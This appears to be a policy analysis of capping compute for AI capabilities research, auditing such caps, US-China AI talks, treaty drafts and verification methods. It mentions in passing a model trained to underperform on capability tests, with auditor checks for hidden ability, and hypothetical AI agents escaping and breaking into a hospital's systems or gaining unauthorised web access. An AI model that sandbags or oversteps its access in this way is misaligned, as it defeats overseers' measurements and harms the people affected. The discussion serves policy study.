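Whether to take compute from customers or from capabilities research depends on how many of the research chips customers can use once development is finished. If they can use all of them, customers lose a lot of service when research slows. Taking compute from customers then cuts the hazard by 0.084 per unit of service they lose, compared with 0.062 for taking it from research. If customers can use none of the freed chips, they lose much less from a delay, and taking compute from research cuts the hazard by 0.111 per unit. Customers alone should give up compute if their eventual share of it is above 63.5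 percent, and capabilities research should contribute as well if their share is lower.

Customers currently seem able to use much more compute. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the price of renting H100 chips on a one-year contract rose 60 percent in a year. But a price rise in a shortage doesn't show that buyers would take several times the current supply, or that chips set up for training would suit them.

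Capabilities research also becomes the cheaper source of compute if a company starts with more than about 64 percent of its compute there. Gan applies this threshold to Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that the compute should come from research. But those uses presumably include safety work and idle chips. If Anthropic divided its compute as the example company does, capabilities research would account for only about 59 percent of the total, and customers would again be the cheaper source.

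In the baseline, customers can fund a constant safety share of compute of about 15 percent, up from 5 percent. If the company spends more of this compute early, catastrophe risk falls from 75 to 51 percent or from 25 to 14 percent, depending on the starting risk. In both cases, cumulative hazard falls by nearly half.

These figures are outputs of a model, not estimates of the real chance of a catastrophe. The 75 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan also set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40 percent. The project had given 40 percent as the risk under its proposed risk ceiling, and Gan assumed the same figure for a pause. A reader who thinks safety research achieves little in a year has no reason to believe the fall to 51 percent. The comparison between sources of compute may be more useful than the probabilities, since it shows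 what people on each side need to find out, such as how much of its research compute a company could sell.

Gan disagrees with Dean and Larsen partly because their plans try to solve different problems. Gan's regulator treats lost services and delay as drawbacks and asks for the safest use of a limited allowance. Dean and Larsen want delay because they hope governments will use the time.

### How a company could get around a cap

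Dean and Larsen say the basic version of their method would fail against companies trying hard to get around a cap. They think stronger auditing could keep the error at around 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reports 15 percent for capabilities under a 15 percent cap might really use 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the cap allows. If it means 6 percent of the reported figure, the company would use at most 15.9 percent.

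A company could get around the cap by labelling capabilities work as something else, perhaps without outright lying. The published sample of 30 projects is one way to detect this. If a tenth of the compute labelled non-capabilities is really capabilities work, the chance that at least one such project appears in the sample is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. But the company writes the project descriptions, and if readers recognise a mislabelled project only one time in five, the chance of catching one falls to 45 percent. Publishing a new sample every two weeks would help, unless readers kept making the same mistake.

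**Hidden and rented compute.** Lifland divides an audit into checking that the compute auditors can see is used as the company claims, and checking that the company has no other compute. The second task is harder. Suppose a company reports 100 units, with 15 for capabilities, and secretly rents another 10 for the same purpose. It then uses 25 of 110 units for capabilities, or 23 percent instead of the reported 15. A company could hide compute in the rental market, since intermediaries now find chips in obscure locations, including what looked like a converted chicken coop. But chips are scarce, and suppliers increasingly demand multi-year contracts with large deposits, which show up in a company's accounts.

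Outside estimates can also help detect omissions. Epoch AI's figures for five developers come with 90 percent ranges, and might reveal that a company had left out half its chips, but probably not a twentieth. A company could also avoid renting anything by having a friendly firm do the research and then buying the results from it. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about this and about relabelling, and want each disclosure to state that the company does neither.

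With 70 percent of a company's compute serving customers, an outside firm could pay to have the company's model generate practice answers, then grade them and sell them back as training data. The company could also train directly on records of ordinary use. The August plan would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on data from customers' use. The November plan allows such training but counts the compute as capabilities work. Neither rule is easy to check when the company has agreed not to keep a customer's conversations, because the log then contains no transcript for an auditor to read.

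A cap limits chip-hours, but researchers keep finding better algorithms that do more with each one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that developers now rely heavily on methods such as generating artificial data and teaching small models to imitate large ones. A cap on all capabilities research covers these methods, unlike a threshold for one training run. It also slows the experiments that lead to better algorithms, though it can't stop researchers from thinking of improvements.

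Under a percentage cap, the compute spent on capabilities can keep growing as a company's total compute grows. If the total doubles every six months, a company that cuts its capabilities share from 66 to 20 percent will have as much capabilities compute as before in about ten months. With a 15 percent cap, this takes about 13 months. Better algorithms shorten the time further. If a company's compute quadruples in a year and each chip-hour becomes twice as productive, 15 percent of the new total can do as much work as 120 percent of the old total. The company's capabilities research is then slower than it would have been without the cap, but faster than it was a year earlier. A percentage cap also gives companies a reason to buy more chips, because under a 15 percent cap each extra 100 chips allow another 15 to be used for capabilities. A limit set in chip-hours would remove this incentive,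 though companies would then argue over whether the largest should get the same allowance as the smallest.

Even a company that obeys the cap may slow down less than the size of the cut in compute suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up three-quarters of the compute it spends on capabilities loses only about 0.6 of a step.

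Opinions differ on how soon anyone could verify a cap. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what can be verified now or in the near future. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a blogger's survey from 1 December, concludes that the technical tools are not ready. The two sources partly address different tasks. Tools that let hostile countries check each other's data centres have to work without trust, whereas an auditor inside an American company can read its logs, talk to its staff and rely on whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project thinks such access, with government enforcement, should be enough within one country.

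### Shares that depend on a capability score

Some plans would apply a cap only when AI becomes dangerous enough, or tighten it as models improve. The AI Futures Project would have the government adjust the compute floors using a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. A hypothetical schedule might let developers use up to 40 percent of their compute to improve capabilities while their models are below a certain score, 20 percent once they pass it, and 10 percent once they pass a higher one.

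Fist, Khan and colleagues propose something similar in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. If pacing becomes necessary, they would first define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and then give companies incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safer work or to spreading existing AI. They aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, so a cap that starts only when the danger appears fits their position better than one that starts in January 2027.

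A trigger requires a measurement that people trust. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests that matter. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the model further on the relevant tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by searching the company's records for signs that it taught the model to underperform.

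The rule also has to specify whose score sets a company's cap. If it is the company's own score, the leader slows down while the others catch up, and a company might stop just below a threshold. If it is the highest score in the industry, companies far behind the frontier have to slow down because of another company's model.

### Legal authority, and whether anyone has agreed

The AI Futures Project wrote in a post that the US government could already require companies to slow down with almost no preparation. A commenter replied that no statute mentions compute allocation or limits on capability. The president might try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but a novel use of it would be risky because the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorise tariffs. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industrial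 capacity, but using it to limit data centres would go against its purpose of increasing production.

The commenter estimated that a new statute would take four to six years to go from first draft to enforceable rule, including 12 to 24 months of public consultation by an agency, and also expected lawsuits. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. Congress could do this after a disaster, but enforcing the law would still require auditors who knew how to read a company's logs. This is a good reason to try out VCAD before there is any cap to enforce.

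The 2026 bills would provide some of the missing authority. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers could demand unredacted records. This would address another objection in the comments, that employee-like access such as METR's at Anthropic is voluntary and a company can withdraw it when the findings become damaging. But the bill would let the government suspend a model only when catastrophe is imminent, and it would not allow a standing limit on how companies divide their compute.

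Companies could also adopt caps voluntarily. A joint cap would raise antitrust problems, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that pacing agreements raise further legal questions about trade secrets and directors' duties to shareholders. A company that set its own cap and published how it allocates compute would avoid the antitrust problem.

Some people who oppose a halt to AI development are still interested in pacing it. ChinaTalk names Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment among those who have laid out how the United States might do this, though he had called "pausing AI" bad policy and worse politics in March 2026.

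No developer is known to have accepted VCAD. Anthropic has come closest, with its estimate for one week in July and its plan to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. VCAD would require it to account for all its compute every two weeks and let an auditor check the result. Larsen and Dean hope that one company's verified restraint would put pressure on others. Amodei's second essay, quoted at length in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes how this can happen. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies more interested in the practice. Thezvi worries that recruits may name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

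Developers also have a commercial reason to refuse. The share of compute going to capabilities would probably jump when a company began a large training run, so a report every two weeks could show its rivals when to expect its next model.

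## Agreements between governments, and the question of China

An American cap on capabilities research would not apply to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Opponents of American restraint argue that it would let China take the lead. Governments have discussed the dangers of advanced AI since 2023, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. No agreement between states yet limits how much compute a developer may use. Researchers have drafted plans for such limits, but these plans rely on inspections that no country has agreed to.

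### Declarations and safety institutes

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit hosted by the British government. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to cooperate on identifying the risks, but they accepted no limits and appointed no inspectors. The declaration led to further summits, including the one in Seoul where companies made their own commitments, and to a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio with experts nominated by 30 countries. China signed the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

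A smaller group of governments has done more practical work. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched a network of AI safety institutes. They announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, and several institutes ran the same tests on one model to see whether their results agreed. Countries can't enforce a common safety threshold in any later treaty if their testers measure the same model differently. The network has no authority over developers, and China was not a founding member. Chinese research institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025.

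In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. In September 2026, 22 leaders issued a declaration on AI at the UN. As a political statement, it doesn't oblige any state to restrain its developers.

### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders first discussed AI risk at a high level in November 2023, near San Francisco, and their officials met in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments still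 reached one agreement in Peru in November 2024, that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to establish a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The next exchange is due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

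The first session of the dialogue had already taken place that month as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reported that Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it. Including AI in the trade talks means that senior officials who already meet regularly will discuss it, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt those discussions.

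Neither side's sentence about the channel defines an incident or names who would answer a call. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests a lower threshold, under which an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would count.

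Triolo says that before the United States and China could warn each other about serious incidents, both would need domestic rules requiring large developers to report them. The United States has no such federal law. California has one, but it gives developers up to 15 days to report most incidents, so an agent could do a great deal of damage abroad before the US government could warn China.

The caller also has to be believed. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, the US government would say it was an accident, but so would a government that had ordered the attack. Records of how the agents escaped would be better evidence, although they could reveal how the developer tests and protects its models. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect such information.

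### What happened in November

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that they also planned a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and United Daily News reported that the dialogue would follow on 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place or what it produced. Three days before it was due, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

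The most specific result from Shenzhen concerns military AI. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first rule would cover an automated system that shoots down an incoming drone, but the second might not.

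No written statement released after the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure "AI remains under human control". Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Checking would be hard even with a clear text, because an officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds is still involved in the decision, and an outsider who saw only the order could not tell how much thought went into it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI in order to decide faster than its opponents,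 which gives it a reason to keep human involvement brief.

Trump also told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

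### What China and its companies have promised

Chinese leaders speak more warmly about international rules than Trump does, but they emphasise access to AI at least as much as limits on it. In July 2026 Xi said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. That policy would complicate a treaty, because even a state that can inspect data centres can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

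Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account run by Chinese state television, set out a more detailed agenda for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed that the two countries define what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen if a country failed to report one. This last point goes beyond anything in the September texts. The account also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could try out cooperation before the federal government did.

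Chinese developers have made voluntary commitments too. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a set of domestic commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. These promises resemble those American companies made to the White House in 2023, and neither set specifies a level of danger at which a company must stop.

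### Two plans for an international limit

*AI 2040: Plan A*, an international plan published by the AI Futures Project, has governments coordinate with each other before they regulate seriously at home. The group has since suggested that it may be more realistic for serious domestic regulation to come first. It also considers its domestic plans, which would reserve most of a developer's compute for customers and safety, promising for an international agreement.

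It also describes how one country could respond to another without a treaty. The United States would first cap the risk its companies may take at the level it could achieve alone. It would then tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules and loosen it if China sped up. Each side would still need reliable information about the other, because a mistaken report that China was racing could set off a real race.

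Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a stricter text in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and sets numerical limits.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
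|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if the coalition's technical body can monitor it |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A developer could not repeat the training of the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model that fell below the EU's threshold, because that training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe.

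The limit on cluster size is low because it has to stop people from training in secret. If each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 chips would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They would pass 10²² in 18 days, so an undeclared cluster could still do some of the training that inspectors are meant to monitor. Better algorithms would let it do more with the same chips, so the draft also bans research that would make such training more efficient. Checking compliance with that ban means monitoring researchers as well as hardware.

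Members could demand an inspection if they suspected a breach. If they had credible evidence that someone was about to build superintelligence, the draft would let them sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by force. This is a much heavier penalty than any company faces under the laws of 2026, and it makes false alarms dangerous. If inspectors checked 500 facilities every month and wrongly reported a breach in one check in a thousand, there would be six false alarms a year. A country that expected to be attacked over a false alarm might choose not to join.

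A fixed limit on the size of training runs is easier to verify than a limit on how a country's developers divide their compute. Under MIRI's rule, inspectors have to establish how large a training run is. If a treaty required developers to use 70 percent of their compute to serve customers, foreign inspectors would also have to learn who the customers were and what each research job was for. Governments are unlikely to give a rival's officials that information.

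### How inspectors could check

Verification would start with counting chips. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how states can let others count what they make without revealing how they make it. Under the treaty, American inspectors spent 13 years stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. They monitored the gates and could examine shipments large enough to contain a banned missile, but didn't need to see the production line.

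Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way, because few factories make the most advanced ones. But chips are small enough to smuggle in a suitcase, unlike missiles, and companies have already bought millions of them. A registry would therefore have to record where each chip went after leaving the factory, and inspectors would have to visit data centres to confirm that the chips were still there.

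| Method | What it could reveal | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owner and declared location of each chip | Sales and export records, but no international registry |
| Site inspection | Missing or undeclared chips, and how they are connected | Inspectors in other industries, but no treaty right to enter foreign AI data centres |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | Governments and researchers use both |
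| Network monitoring | Whether many chips are training one model together | Commercial equipment, but none that rival states have agreed to trust |
| Checks on workloads | Whether a job matches its description | Research prototypes |

Power records could expose a secret project on the scale of a frontier developer's, but not a cluster just above MIRI's limit of 16 H100s. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small power station supplies. Sixteen draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as one public charger for electric cars.

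Network monitoring relies on a difference between training and inference. When chips train a large model together, they constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot sends each customer a little text. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips so that each group could serve customers but not join the others in a large training run. This works less well when a model trains by practising tasks, because much of that training consists of writing answers, which looks like ordinary use.

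To check a workload, inspectors could have the owner store a tamper-proof record of what its chips did, then rerun random parts of it on chips the inspectors trusted. If 2 percent of the record were false, a sample of 200 parts would include at least one false part 98 percent of the time. The sample would not reveal chips the owner had hidden, so this method works only with a registry and inspections.

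Satellite monitoring and routine inspections could begin early. Proving to a hostile government what a computing job was for, without revealing the code, will take longer.

### Whether American restraint hands China the lead

The usual objection to the United States limiting its developers without a treaty is that China would continue at the same speed and overtake it. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, disputes this. It estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work.

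Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months if capability follows compute as it has in the past. It estimated that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead, or 6.5 months, through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. Adding those 6.5 months to the current seven gives an estimated gap of 13.5 months without distillation.

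Chinese developers have other ways of following. They can copy methods that Americans have already shown to work and buy training data months later at a much lower price. They may also benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following is worth more than 6.5 months. If American developers held back every new model for six extra months, Chinese developers would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. A limit on compute would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

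The table gives rough estimates of how long the United States could slow down before China caught up. It assumes that the two countries would otherwise advance at the same steady speed, and that China keeps to that speed while the United States slows down. The first column of results starts from today's gap of about seven months. The second starts from a gap of 13.5 months, as if Chinese developers had already lost everything they gain from following American work.

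| American slowdown | Months until China draws level, from 7 months behind | Months until China draws level, from 13.5 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter slower | 28 | 54 |
| Half speed | 14 | 27 |
| Complete halt | 7 | 13.5 |

In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has halted, which falls between the two results in the last row. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead if it didn't slow China too. But a halt lasting years would need China's agreement or some other way to slow Chinese developers.

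### Weak points in the estimate

The 13-month figure is sensitive to the ratio of American to Chinese compute. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, each worth a little over three months, so with an eightfold advantage the American lead without any Chinese copying would be about ten months. Evidence on how much distillation helps is also scarce, and the Institute for Progress relied partly on experiments by a single company, DeepSeek.

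According to ChinaTalk, the true American lead may be about two months longer than Epoch AI's figure, because American developers often keep their best models internal for months. A longer lead would mean that copying American work has helped China less. If compute alone should produce a lead of 13 months and the real lead is nine, copying has gained China only four months.

China may also lose access to some of this help before any slowdown begins. American developers now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block distillers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, Chinese developers will depend more on their own work, so an American slowdown would do less to slow them. ChinaTalk doubts that it will last, because resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies and users can still see the steps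 a model takes when it writes and runs code. Anthropic linked 151 million exchanges with its models to one campaign by Alibaba that targeted software engineering and long tasks.

ChinaTalk disputes the view that Chinese developers can compensate for scarce chips with better algorithms. It argues that companies with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more improvements themselves, and that good Chinese ideas also spread to American companies. This is reasonable to expect on average, but it doesn't rule out a single discovery that one side keeps secret.

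### The case for keeping ahead

Bessent argues that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. A defender with a better model can find and repair flaws before an attacker finds them. On this view, even a slowdown that leaves the United States slightly ahead would give defenders less time to make those repairs.

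A lead measured in months could also become more valuable if AI starts to speed up AI research, because seven months might then separate two very different levels of capability. China is already closest to the United States in coding, according to ChinaTalk, and coding is the skill such research needs most. This gives more reason to worry about a slowdown late in the race than about one now. But late in the race is also when the danger of losing control of AI is greatest, and when the AI Futures Project most wants to slow down.

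Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This makes an agreement harder to reach, because a country that expects to catch up has less reason to accept limits while it is behind. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks.

Chip sales may affect the American lead more than a short delay would. By the Institute for Progress's method, doubling China's compute would cut the lead by about three months, more than twice the effect of a six-week delay. Bessent says the H200 remains the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence and that Chinese companies have ordered few. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Such controls make it safer for the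 United States to slow down alone, but the Chinese delegation complained about them in Switzerland in 2024, when the Americans wanted to talk about runaway AI.
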